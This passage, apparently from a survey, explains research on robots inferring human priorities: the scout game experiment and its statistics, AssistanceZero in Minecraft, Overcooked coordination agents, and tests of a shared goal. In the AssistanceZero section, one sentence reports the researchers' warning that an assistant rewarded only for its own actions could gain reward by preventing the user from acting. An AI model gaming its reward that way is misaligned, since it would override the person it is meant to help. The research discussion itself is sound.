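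The scouts also lack the feedback these algorithms need. They see the scores on the separate goals but never the weighted total. If they did see it, they could work out the weights from a few rounds of scores without asking the user anything.

A mission is also far too short for the $T^{3/4}$ bound to be informative. With eight possible answers, two possible robot responses and 18 rounds, the bound's main term is about 200, before constants and logarithms, while the most that anyone could earn is 18. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case closest to the scouts', a long interaction in which the user's goal stays the same.

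## Choosing proposals and explaining them

Each time the scouts make proposals, they can try to learn as much as possible from the user's answers or show the plan they rate highest. These aims often conflict. A robot learns most from an answer it can't predict, so its most informative question is often about a plan it is unsure of. But if it keeps proposing such plans, the user may decide that it has misunderstood the mission.

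### The most informative question or the best plan

Suppose the scouts assign an 80% chance to the user being "speed first" and a 20% chance to the user being "bombs first". Each type of user puts a weight of 0.7 on their main goal and 0.1 on each other goal. One scout can propose either of two routes. Compared with its ordinary route, a shortcut gains 0.4 on speed and 0.2 on mapping, while the detour from the earlier examples loses 0.4 on speed but gains 0.8 on bombs and 0.2 on mapping. The rationality parameter is still 4.

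| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Value by the scouts' average weights | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Chance that a speed-first user accepts | 77% | 33% |
| Chance that a bombs-first user accepts | 56% | 90% |
| Expected information from the answer (bits) | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The last row shows how much the answer reduces the entropy of the scouts' belief on average. Standard active learning methods, in which a learner picks its own questions, would choose the detour because the answer to it gives about seven times as much information.

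Yuan and colleagues have the scouts propose the shortcut because the scouts currently estimate that it is the better plan. They argue that uncertain questions make robots seem unreliable and hide the robots' current estimate. A user who puts speed first might see the detour and conclude that the scouts prioritize bombs, when they are 80% sure that speed matters more.

Proposing the best plan can also yield more information than the table shows. A bombs-first user who sees three proposals that all ignore the circuits can tell that the scouts have misjudged their priorities, and may refuse the shortcut to correct them. If such users refuse it 80% of the time instead of 44%, and the scouts allow for this, the expected information from the shortcut rises to 0.16 bits, the same as for the detour. The amount of information the scouts lose by proposing their best plan therefore depends on how willing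 users are to refuse a plan in order to correct them.

Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose their best plan to every user in the experiment, so the results don't show whether more informative questions would have damaged trust or sped up learning. The scouts also could not have calculated the last row of the table from their single set of weights.

If the scouts always propose the best plan, they rarely test a goal they already give little weight. When their salvage weight falls too low, they stop proposing routes to gold, and the user can object only by refusing routes that ignore the gold. The user could also refuse those routes because of bombs or mapping, so the reason for a refusal is unclear. As a compromise, a designer could have the scouts propose the most informative plan among those almost as good as the best one. The detour in the table would not qualify, since it is worth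 0.29 less than the shortcut.

### What an explanation contains

Without an explanation, the user sees a route on the map and a sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." A brief explanation adds the route's main benefit, such as being among the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. A full explanation also gives the drawbacks, such as less mapping and salvage, and describes how the scouts' weights have been changing.

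The user learns more about the scouts' weights from a proposal's drawbacks than from its benefits. If a scout proposes a route because it saves time, the user learns that the scouts give speed some weight. If the user also knows that the route gains 0.4 on speed and loses 0.6 on salvage, and that nothing else changes, then the scouts must value speed at least 1.5 times as much as salvage. The scouts can infer the same kind of inequality from the user's answers. The published example of a full explanation names the goals that gain and lose but gives no amounts, so a user could make only a rough version of this inference.

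### How the scouts choose their words

The explanation program fills in sentence templates. Each template has attributes, such as whether it compares the plan with an alternative or names a target. After every round, the user rates their satisfaction with the proposals and explanations, and the program uses these ratings to choose the next templates.

In a doctoral thesis from the same project, *Multimodal Conversation Modeling via Neural Perception, Structure Learning, and Communication*, Zheng (2021) bases this choice on a hidden Markov model. The model tracks the user's preferences about explanations, which change over time and which the program can't observe directly.

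Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the user wanting detail and wanting brevity. It shows a long explanation and gets a poor rating, which is three times as likely from a user who wants brevity. The probability that the user wants brevity rises to 0.75. If there is a 10% chance that the preference changes before the next round, the probability then falls to 0.70. The program switches to shorter templates, but the probability never gets so high that a few later ratings can't reverse the choice.

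Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of understanding, because a user may rate a short, confident sentence highly and still misjudge what the scouts believe. In the experiment, users also estimated the scouts' weights, which tests understanding directly, but the explanation program did not use those estimates.

The program also shortens messages it has already given. Yuan and colleagues call the short versions "ritualized", a term from research on how infants and apes develop signals. A chimpanzee that often starts play by hitting another may come to raise an arm as an invitation, because the other has learned what usually follows. Similarly, a scout can use a short message once the user has seen the full one. This saves reading time, but a user who missed or forgot the full message may not understand the short one.

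An earlier study of the game had a separate group for these shortened explanations. In data from 35 people reported in *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021), the scouts' weights came closer to the true ones when users saw explanations than when they saw only proposals. The 2022 experiment had no separate group for shortened messages or for fixed wording, so it can't show whether shortening the messages or choosing among templates helped. Zheng reports that explanations chosen by the hidden Markov model were more natural than a rule-based system's and helped gain users' trust.

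Robots can also save the user's time by explaining only when there is a misunderstanding. Gao describes a robot for a cooking game that estimates what its human partner thinks the plan is. If the plan the partner most probably has in mind matches the robot's own, the robot says nothing; otherwise, it explains. Scouts could use a similar rule, though they would need to keep estimating what the user thinks their weights are.

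### The 2022 experiment

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned people to see proposals only, proposals with brief explanations, or proposals with both brief and full explanations. The scouts planned and learned in the same way in all three groups.

The participants were students at the University of California's San Diego and Los Angeles campuses, who played in a web browser for course credit. They read the rules, watched videos and took a multiple-choice test. Anyone who failed the test twice or took more than 20 minutes on this stage could not continue, which left 167 people. Yuan and colleagues then removed 19 who failed attention checks during the game and 13 whose results were outliers.

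| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test of the rules | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Also passed the attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Left after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average rounds of proposals | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes played | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The games were slightly shorter than the 18 rounds that Yuan and colleagues assume when calculating the game's complexity. With three answers a round, the scouts had 46 to 49 answers to learn from. Games with full explanations took 44% longer than games with brief ones, at about two minutes a round instead of 1.4.

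Every two rounds, users set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' current weights were. Every five rounds, they said how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought the scouts' actions were to cause harm. The scouts did not learn from any of these answers.

### Kendall's tau

To compare two sets of weights, Yuan and colleagues ranked the goals in each set and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Take every pair of goals and check whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ are in opposite orders, then without ties

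$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. The share of pairs in the right order is $(1+\tau)/2$, because $C$ and $D$ together make up all the pairs.

Four goals make six pairs. Suppose the true order is speed, bombs, mapping, salvage, and the scouts' order is speed, mapping, bombs, salvage. Five pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and 83% of the pairs are right. A tau of 0.2 means 60% of pairs are right, 0.4 means 70%, and 0.5 means 75%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing.

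The percentages from this conversion are approximate for the actual experiment, because at least two of the game's seven sets of true weights contain ties. If the true weights are 0.7 for speed and 0.1 for each of the other three goals, only the three pairs that include speed have a right order. Scouts that rank speed first and the others in any order would score 0.5 if all six pairs count in the denominator, or 0.71 with a common correction for ties.

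Tau also doesn't account for the size of the weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.40 for speed, 0.30 for bombs, 0.20 for mapping and 0.10 for salvage. An estimate of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 has a perfect tau of 1, while a second estimate of 0.40, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.10 has a tau of 0.67. Under the true weights, a route that gains 0.4 on speed and loses 0.6 on salvage has a net gain of 0.10, so the scouts should take it. The first estimate gives a net loss of 0.02, which would lead them to reject the route, while the second gives the correct gain. Edmonds avoids this problem by measuring the straight-line distance between the true and estimated weights, which is 0.18 for the first estimate and 0.08 for the second.

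### What the scouts learned about the users

The tau between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full explanations. In all three groups, the scouts' ranking matched the true one significantly better at the end of the game than at the beginning. The groups differed significantly by a quarter of the way through the game, and the differences lasted to the end.

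Without explanations, the scouts ordered about 60% of pairs correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Explanations clearly helped, but even with full explanations the scouts misordered about one pair in four.

The match levelled off after about a quarter of the game, which is roughly four rounds or a dozen answers. That is fast enough to be useful on a short mission, but the remaining dozen rounds did little to correct the ranking. The experiment doesn't show whether the users had nothing more to convey through yes-or-no answers to these proposals or the scouts couldn't learn more from those answers with this update.

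Brief and full explanations did not differ significantly in how well the scouts learned, but the study could easily have missed a small difference. With 45 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

### What the users learned about the scouts

Yuan and colleagues also used tau to compare the users' slider settings with the scouts' actual weights. Users who saw only proposals were no better at estimating these weights at the end of the game than at the beginning (p = 0.78), while those who received brief or full explanations improved. From the halfway point onwards, users with full explanations made significantly better estimates than either other group. Users with brief explanations did better than those who saw only proposals, but only at the end of the game.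 Estimates levelled off about halfway through the game with full explanations and about three quarters of the way through with brief ones.

Some of the gap between the groups could have arisen without any understanding of the scouts. Users who ignored the scouts and set the sliders to their own true weights would have matched the scouts' weights with a tau of about 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Tau would be higher with explanations because the scouts had learned more in those groups. But the scouts learned about equally well with brief and full explanations, so the advantage of full over brief is harder to dismiss and is the best evidence in the experiment that explanations helped users understand the robots.

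The tests' degrees of freedom imply that the comparison between the beginning and end of the game used settings from only 39 of the 45 people in the proposal-only group and 40 of the 45 in the full-explanation group. The others may have been excluded because they left all four sliders equal at first, which gives no ranking to compare.

A better understanding of the scouts did not lead to better feedback. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the map and three scouts may already have taken up all of the users' attention, so they could not use the extra detail. Alternatively, with only eight possible combinations of answers in a round, users may have been able to pick the best one without knowing much about the scouts' weights. A further experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by letting users give richer feedback, such as a reason for each refusal. If full explanations then helped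 the scouts learn more than brief ones did, the yes-or-no answers had been limiting what users could teach them.

Yuan and colleagues think that explanations help users understand the scouts' estimate, and that users then give better feedback. The timing in the brief-explanation group doesn't fit this well. By a quarter of the way through, scouts in that group had learned more than those in the proposal-only group, but the users' estimates of the scouts' weights were not significantly better until the end. A simpler account is that a coloured line on a map doesn't show how good a route is for each goal. Once the scouts explain that the route saves time, a user who cares about speed can judge it properly. The user's answers are then better evidence about their weights, even if they don't know the scouts' estimate.

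A designer could test this by giving one group a neutral description of each route's benefits and drawbacks, and another group only the scouts' current weights. If the scouts learned as much with the neutral description, the designer could provide it without building a program that models the user's preferences.

### Why trust did not differ

Users' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the three groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so users had little reason to distrust them even without explanations. They also suggest that a short game may not be enough for people to see the scouts as socially intelligent. They hoped that later work would let users ask the robots what would happen under other plans.

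This result is consistent with Zheng's finding about trust, because Zheng compared explanations from two systems, while the 2022 experiment compared different amounts of explanation. The form of the explanations may matter too. Edmonds describes a study in which people watched videos of a robot opening medicine bottles. Trust was highest among people who saw displays of both the robot's planned actions and the forces on its gripper. People who got a text explanation, the form the scouts also used, trusted the robot about as much as those who got none.

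Higher trust would not clearly have been a success. Scouts that get a quarter of the pairs wrong deserve limited trust, and if an explanation made users accept their plans more readily, the scouts could receive less corrective feedback. A better test would be whether users trust the scouts more when the scouts' weights are close to the true ones.

### How far the results can be trusted

Random assignment makes the experiment a fair test of explanations, apart from the removal of outliers. The experiment does not measure the benefit of the teaching-aware update, because the scouts in every group used it. Researchers could measure that benefit by running some games with only the literal update, ideally both with and without explanations, since users who understand the scouts better may also teach them better.

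Some of this is possible without new participants, because Yuan and colleagues published their code and data. A researcher could feed the recorded answers to the literal update and compare its weights with those the scouts learned. This would show how the two updates interpret the same answers, but not how a whole game would have gone, since different weights would have led to different proposals.

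Unlike the brief explanations, the full ones included the costs of each plan, the changes in the scouts' weights and a separate panel on the screen. The experiment introduced all three together, so a designer can't tell from it which is worth the user's extra ten minutes.

The removal of outliers is a more serious problem because it depended on the outcome the experiment was meant to measure. Yuan and colleagues excluded anyone whose alignment score, at any point in the game, was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of scores) above or below that middle half. This removed four people from the proposal-only group, two from the brief-explanation group and seven from the full-explanation group.

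Excluding 13 of the 148 participants could have affected the results. Suppose the reported taus are averages, and the seven people removed from the full-explanation group had scores of −0.5 while the four removed from the proposal-only group had scores of 0.9. Including everyone would then lower the full-explanation average from 0.5 to 0.37 and raise the proposal-only average from 0.2 to 0.26, removing most of the gap. This is a deliberately unfavourable case, and the real scores may have been quite different. But designers need to know about users whose scouts learn the wrong priorities, so an analysis should at least report the results with and without the outliers.

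The participants also had an easier task than a real supervisor would. Their priorities never changed, and they could look them up as four percentages at any time. The experiment therefore tested whether people could convey known numbers through yes-or-no answers, not how they work out what they want. The participants were also students who had passed a test on the rules, and regular slider questions reminded them to think about what the scouts believed. All three groups answered these questions, so the questions can't explain the differences between groups, but they may have made every participant a better teacher than a user who is never asked such questions.

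Yuan and colleagues left the effect of alignment on task performance to future work, and they didn't publish a comparison of the groups' overall game scores. Ranking the user's goals more accurately might not improve the mission if the scouts would have chosen similar routes anyway. Full explanations also took extra time. This carried no penalty in the game but could matter a great deal at a bomb site. Brief explanations look like the better default, because they gave the scouts about as much useful feedback in far less time. Full explanations make more sense when the user has to know what the robots believe, for example before leaving them to work alone.

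### Follow-up work

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment with new participants. BIGAI, a Beijing institute that took part in the research, published a news article, *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, in which Gao said the team planned to apply the method to more tasks and to physical robots. Yuan wanted robots to carry over what they learn about a person from one task to the next.

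*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) tested a robot that adapts to a person's values, and found that adapting improved trust when the robot had no good initial estimate of those values. A review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), concludes that researchers still don't understand well how continued interaction affects alignment.

Researchers have made more progress on measuring the user's side. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) develops a questionnaire about how well a system's values seem to match a person's own. The researchers tested its questions on 601 people, using six scenarios that included a self-driving car, a household robot and a medical care robot. Participants watched videos of the systems or read about them, but did not supervise them. If the scout experiment were repeated, such a questionnaire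 could measure whether users feel that the scouts share their priorities, but the sliders would still be needed to check whether the users are right.

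## Building a test game and scoring the inference

In a test game, the experimenter chooses the user's priorities, tells the user what they are and hides them from the robots. The experimenter can then compare the robots' estimate with the true priorities. Designers cannot make this check at a real bomb site, because nobody has written the user's priorities down.

A hidden goal is not enough, because robots can also score well without inferring anything. A good test game closes off the easy routes:

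| The game needs | In the scout game | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden goal that the experimenter knows | A set of four weights that only the user sees | Nobody can score the robots' estimate |
| A narrow channel | A yes or no to each of three proposals | Users can simply state the weights |
| Goals that conflict | Inspecting, mapping and salvaging all take time | One route suits every user |
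| A rule against steering | One set of proposals per round | The robots can succeed by obeying |

Whether goals conflict depends on the map as well as the rules. If all the circuits and gold lie along the shortest path, every user wants the same route. A designer can check for this before recruiting anyone by running each map twice, once with robots that know the user's true weights and once with robots that always give each goal a weight of 0.25. If the first team scores 0.70 by the true weights and the second scores 0.50, inferring the weights can improve the score. If the second team scores 0.68, the map is a poor test because inference can add very little.

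### A large game that hides only four weights

Yuan and colleagues compare the size of the scout game with that of chess. They estimate the size of the game tree, which contains every sequence of moves that could occur. The scouts plan about 35 steps ahead on average, with $2^{12}$ (4,096) joint options at each step:

$$(2^{12})^{35} = 2^{420} \approx 10^{126}$$

Their figure for chess is $10^{123}$. A user who plays 18 rounds, with eight possible combinations of answers in each, can produce $8^{18}$, or about $10^{16}$, different sequences. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but neither number measures how hard it is to infer the weights.

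The first number describes the planning problem. A larger board would make the tree much bigger, but the scouts would still have only four weights to find. The second number grows with every extra round, even though the extra answers make the inference easier.

The number of goals the robots have to tell apart is a more useful measure. In steps of five percentage points, there are 1,771 ways to divide 100% among four goals. Identifying the right division takes $\log_2 1771$, or about 10.8 bits of information. A round of three yes-or-no answers gives at most 3 bits, so four rounds would be enough if every answer were as informative as possible.

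Real answers carry much less information. Even the detour, the more informative proposal in the earlier example, was expected to yield only 0.16 bits. At that rate, the scouts would need about 68 answers, but a game of 18 rounds provides only 54. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from uninformative proposals and unreliable answers. The size of the tree matters only indirectly, because it forces the scouts to plan from a shortlist.

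### A house as the hidden goal

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with a far larger set of possible goals. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a user and one AI assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The user sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks already there and what the user does. Both can move, place or break a block, or do nothing. The game has over 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are available at any moment.

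The reward depends on the edit distance $d$, which is the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to finish the house:

$$R = d(\text{before}) - d(\text{after})$$

A correct action scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. (The published formula has the two distances the other way round, which would reward mistakes, but the text beside it describes the reward correctly.)

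Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over $10^{400}$, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. If all were equally likely, identifying one would take about 1,330 bits. Real houses are much more predictable, because a few blocks of a wall or roof suggest where the rest will go. The assistant can also start helping before it knows much about the house, for example by digging the foundation, though it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

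The building game meets the first requirement in the table but not the others. Users can show what they want by building it, and can even build the whole house themselves. They also don't have to trade one part of the house off against another, since every correct block is worth one point. The game therefore tests whether an assistant can infer a detailed design, but not whether it can learn how a user weighs speed against bomb inspection.

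### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards tend to follow them. During training, the assistant practised with a simulated user. The assistant could easily build a house when it knew the design, but it learned to build almost nothing when the design was hidden.

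The scoring rule helps explain this. If the assistant has a probability $p$ of choosing the right block, placing it earns $2p - 1$ on average. An untrained assistant that picks one of nine block types at random is right at most 1/9 of the time, so it earns at most about −0.78 per block on average. Doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant learns to stop building before it learns to guess better. Later, a block it is 60% sure of would earn 0.2 on average but lose a point 40% of the time. The shared reward also rises and falls with the user's actions. PPO has to learn both what the user wants and how to act on it from this one noisy number.

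Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant could gain reward by doing the work itself and preventing the user from acting.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by simulating many possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and the result of every move. The assistant doesn't know what the user will do next or which blocks are correct, so a neural network has to predict both. From the history of the game, the network also suggests promising actions and estimates the future reward. The assistant then chooses an action as follows:

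1. Pick a promising assistant action to simulate.
2. Draw a user action from the network's predictions.
3. Work out where the blocks would be, and average the reward over the possible houses.
4. Repeat from there until the simulation reaches a situation that the search has not examined before.
5. Estimate the future reward in that situation, and use it to update the value of the actions that led there.

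After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that it simulated most often.

The experimenter's knowledge of the goal also helps in training. After each practice game, the network can compare its predicted blocks with the real design, which gives a much clearer signal than the reward. Robots that learned only from real missions would have no known goal to compare their predictions with.

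In tests on new houses, the simulated user completed more of the house with AssistanceZero and did less of the work:

| Assistant | House completed | User's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the simulations after training and let the network choose actions directly. But it needed a memory of earlier moves, and a version without one contributed nothing.

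### Simulated users that plan, imitate or do both

An assistant can learn bad habits if the simulated user it trains with is unrealistic, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users. Two were planners, trained to build efficiently alone. Three were imitators, which learned to copy people from up to 18 recorded games by five players, with an expert human helping in half of the games. The last three used piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but starts from those an imitator would be likely to take.

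The table shows the two planners, the best imitator, and the best piKL user. The second column gives the typical (geometric mean) probability that each assigned to the actions people took, calculated from the published scores assuming they use natural logarithms.

| | Probability of people's actions | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with PPO | 0.0005% | 96% | 100% |
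| Planner trained with AlphaZero | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitator | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| piKL | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The planners built much faster than people and predicted people's actions badly. The imitator predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because small mistakes led it into situations that the recordings did not cover. The piKL user predicted almost as well and built at about the same pace as people, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues considered people's pace when choosing its balance between planning and imitation.

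They then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated users and tested each assistant with all eight. Training with the piKL users produced the best assistants overall, and training with the planners produced the worst. The most accurate predictor was therefore not the best training partner. Milli and Dragan similarly found that a better model of people's actions did not lead to better inferences about their goals.

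A designer could simulate all three kinds of user for the scout game. A simple planner could use the logistic formula for accepting a proposal, an imitator could learn from the answers Yuan and colleagues published, and a combined model could start from the imitator and favour answers that help the mission. At least one simulated user should differ from the scouts' user model. If the simulated user and the scouts' model both use the logistic formula with a rationality parameter of 4, a good score shows only that the inference works when its assumptions are true.

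### AssistanceZero with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL user to compare AssistanceZero with two other assistants. One predicted the user's next action and took it when confident, like a program that autocompletes code. The other started from the same network and was then trained to copy the expert human helper. These two assistants reduced the user's building actions from 245 to 240 and 241, respectively, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179. The copying assistant may have done badly because it had only nine recorded games of the expert to learn from.

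Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in an order that varied between people. They did not know which helper they had. They rated the copying assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

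Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had placed several blocks wrongly and the user broke one or two, it removed the others. The scouts need a similar ability, because when the user refuses one scout's route, the other two should also change what they propose.

The study was small, and its participants, like the students in the scout experiment, had an exact description of the goal in front of them.

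### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

Assistants trained with the wrong partners can look much better than they are. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained with copies of themselves cooperated well with those copies but much worse with people. Two copies can settle on a habit, such as always passing on the left, that a new partner doesn't share. Agents trained with an imitation of human players did better with people.

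Researchers have since trained agents with many different partners, but the kitchen they train in matters too. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones. A method that varied both the kitchens and the partners did better. Testing only on a map used in training would not have shown this, so a designer should keep some maps and some simulated users out of training.

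*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports generally lower scores with people than with AI partners, and attributes this to differences in the participants' experience of the game. The researchers also counted collisions per delivery, which reveals poor coordination even when the team delivers the food. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write the players' strategies as programs. Each pair of programs plays 1,024 games, which gives precise scores for how well the programs play with each other but doesn't measure how well they play with people.

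*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests what happens when a partner changes strategy halfway through a game. A version of the agent that assumed the partner's strategy would stay the same had assigned so much probability to the old strategy that it never recovered. The full version used a "fixed-share" method, which repeatedly returns a little probability to every strategy.

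Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure its partner is using strategy A when the partner switches to B. If each new observation is three times as likely under B, ordinary Bayesian updating takes seven observations to favour B. If the agent redistributes 10% of its probability equally between A and B before each update, it takes three. Scouts could handle changing priorities the same way if they kept a probability for each set of weights.

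A cooking game can also reward agents that hardly cooperate, if one cook can do most of the work alone. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) avoids this with kitchens where players in teams of two and three need one another to score well. But most Overcooked research tests cooperation on a recipe that both players know, so a high score doesn't show that an agent can discover what its partner wants.

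### Inferring the goals of other machines

Robots may also have to infer the goals of other robots, for example when they join a team that another company built. In *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues start with a library of behaviour recordings, each labelled with the reward behind it. During a game, their agents compare what their teammates do with the recordings, and assign more probability to the rewards behind the closest matches. The agents have also practised with many possible rewards, so they can change their behaviour without retraining.

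In a version of the combat game StarCraft, the hidden reward is a trade-off between keeping one's own side healthy and damaging the enemy, similar to the scouts' weights. On one map, the agents played with 11 kinds of unfamiliar teammates and earned an average reward of 2.31. Agents that always played aggressively earned 2.07, and the best agents that had trained for many rewards without inferring the current one earned 1.80. In a simpler chasing game, the teammates changed their reward every 20 epochs (blocks of play), and the agents adapted within 5 to 10 epochs.

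Zhang and colleagues also prove that acting on the most probable reward may not lead to the best behaviour, while acting on an unbiased estimate does. Suppose the scouts estimate a 60% chance that the user weights speed at 0.6 and bombs at 0.4, and a 40% chance that the user cares only about bombs. A detour that gains 1 on bombs and loses 1 on speed is worth −0.2 to the first user and 1 to the second. The scouts would skip it if they considered only the more probable user, but its expected value is 0.28.

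All the teammates in these games were programs, and the agents could watch everything they did. A person who only answers yes or no gives the scouts much less information, and may also choose answers to teach them.

### Six levels of intent

The simulated search-and-rescue platform in *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* covers more of what an operator might intend. It sorts the intentions of an operator with one drone and one ground vehicle into six levels:

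| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | How the operator understands the situation | This is now a rescue |
| 5. Effects | Goals | Reach the survivor |
| 4. Values | Trade-offs and limits | Stability before speed |
| 3. Generic | Standard plans | A search pattern or detour |
| 2. Implementation | Control of the vehicle | Braking or steering |
| 1. Physical | Commands and physical surroundings | The camera picture or terrain |

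The scout game hides only the fourth level. A user could also refuse because of another level, such as a different understanding of the situation, but the scouts would still treat the refusal as evidence about the weights.

In the platform's example mission, the operator finds debris between the ground vehicle and a survivor. The operator first decides not to use the drone, to save time, then judges the debris dangerous and puts stability ahead of speed. One fixed set of weights might not explain both trade-offs. The platform records what the operator looks at as well as what they do, which could help robots infer why the priority changed.

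However, the experimenter in the example did not give the operator a set of priorities in advance. To turn the platform into a test game, researchers could assign priorities before each mission and change them at a known moment, such as when a second survivor appears. They could then measure how long the robots take to detect the change.

### Four tests of a shared goal

After the game, the simplest score is rank agreement between the true and estimated goals, such as Kendall's tau. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) instead measures rank agreement on behaviour, comparing how a person and a reward function order the same examples. People who could see this score picked the better of the available reward functions 93% of the time, compared with 65% without it. For the scouts, ranking whole routes would avoid penalising errors in the weights that don't affect any decision.

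Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four tests that ask people about both goals and behaviour. They meant them to measure how well a person understands a robot's reward, but designers can also use them to see how well a robot has understood a person. In a later version, feature ranking replaced one of the original tests:

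| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Names what matters and says what matters more | Items on both lists, divided by all different items |
| Feature ranking | Ranks the entries on a supplied list | The same |
| Best demonstration | Draws the best path | Reward of that path, divided by the highest possible reward |
| Preference elicitation | Chooses between paths | Share of choices that match the robot's |

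*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) uses the tests to score a drone interface and gives an example of free response. In it, the user names trails and streams, and ranks trails higher. The robot's estimate contains trails, streams and woods, in that order.

| Item | User | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trails matter | Yes | Yes |
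| Streams matter | Yes | Yes |
| Woods matter | – | Yes |
| Trails above streams | Yes | Yes |
| Trails above woods | – | Yes |
| Streams above woods | – | Yes |

Three of the six items are on both lists, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5. The robot correctly ranked everything the user mentioned, but one extra feature added three items that aren't on the user's list. If the robot had left out the woods and put streams above trails, two of four items would match, and the score would again be 0.5. These are different mistakes, so a designer should report which items differ as well as the score.

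The lowest possible score depends on the game, so a score of 0.5 in one game may not mean the same as 0.5 in another. If the scouts and the user both list all four goals but in opposite orders, the four goals still match and none of the comparisons do. That makes 4 matches out of 16 different items, a score of 0.25.

In the original version of the second test, people chose from a list that included features the robot did not use. Adding such options could help reveal a goal missing from the scouts' list. For example, if the experimenter adds "getting all three scouts back" and many users choose it, the designer has probably left out something important. The questions can be simple. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) asked people to rank areas of a grid by importance and to click on the squares in the best path.

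The best-demonstration score needs care because it depends on where the reward scale starts. If the user's path earns 8 points and the best path earns 10, the score is 0.8. Adding 90 points to every path keeps their ranking the same but raises the score to 0.98. In a test game, the experimenter can also do the reverse and score the robots' chosen path with the user's true weights.

### Passing one test and failing another

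In this invented example, the user's true weights are 0.40 for speed, 0.30 for bombs, 0.20 for mapping and 0.10 for salvage. There are two possible routes:

| Goal | Direct route | Route past the gold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bombs | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mapping | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Salvage | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value to the user | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Two teams of scouts have estimated the weights, and the experimenter gives them three of the tests:

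| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Weight on bombs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Weight on mapping | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Weight on salvage | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Feature ranking | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Best demonstration | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Choice between the routes | Wrong | Right |

Team A uses the weights from the earlier example of a perfect Kendall's tau. It gives salvage too much weight and goes for the gold. Team B ranks half the pairs of goals wrongly but still chooses as the user would. However, Team B would wrongly refuse the earlier detour, which loses 0.4 on speed and gains 0.8 on bombs and 0.2 on mapping, while Team A would correctly take it. The routes in a preference test should therefore cover every important trade-off, including those the robots rarely meet during the game.

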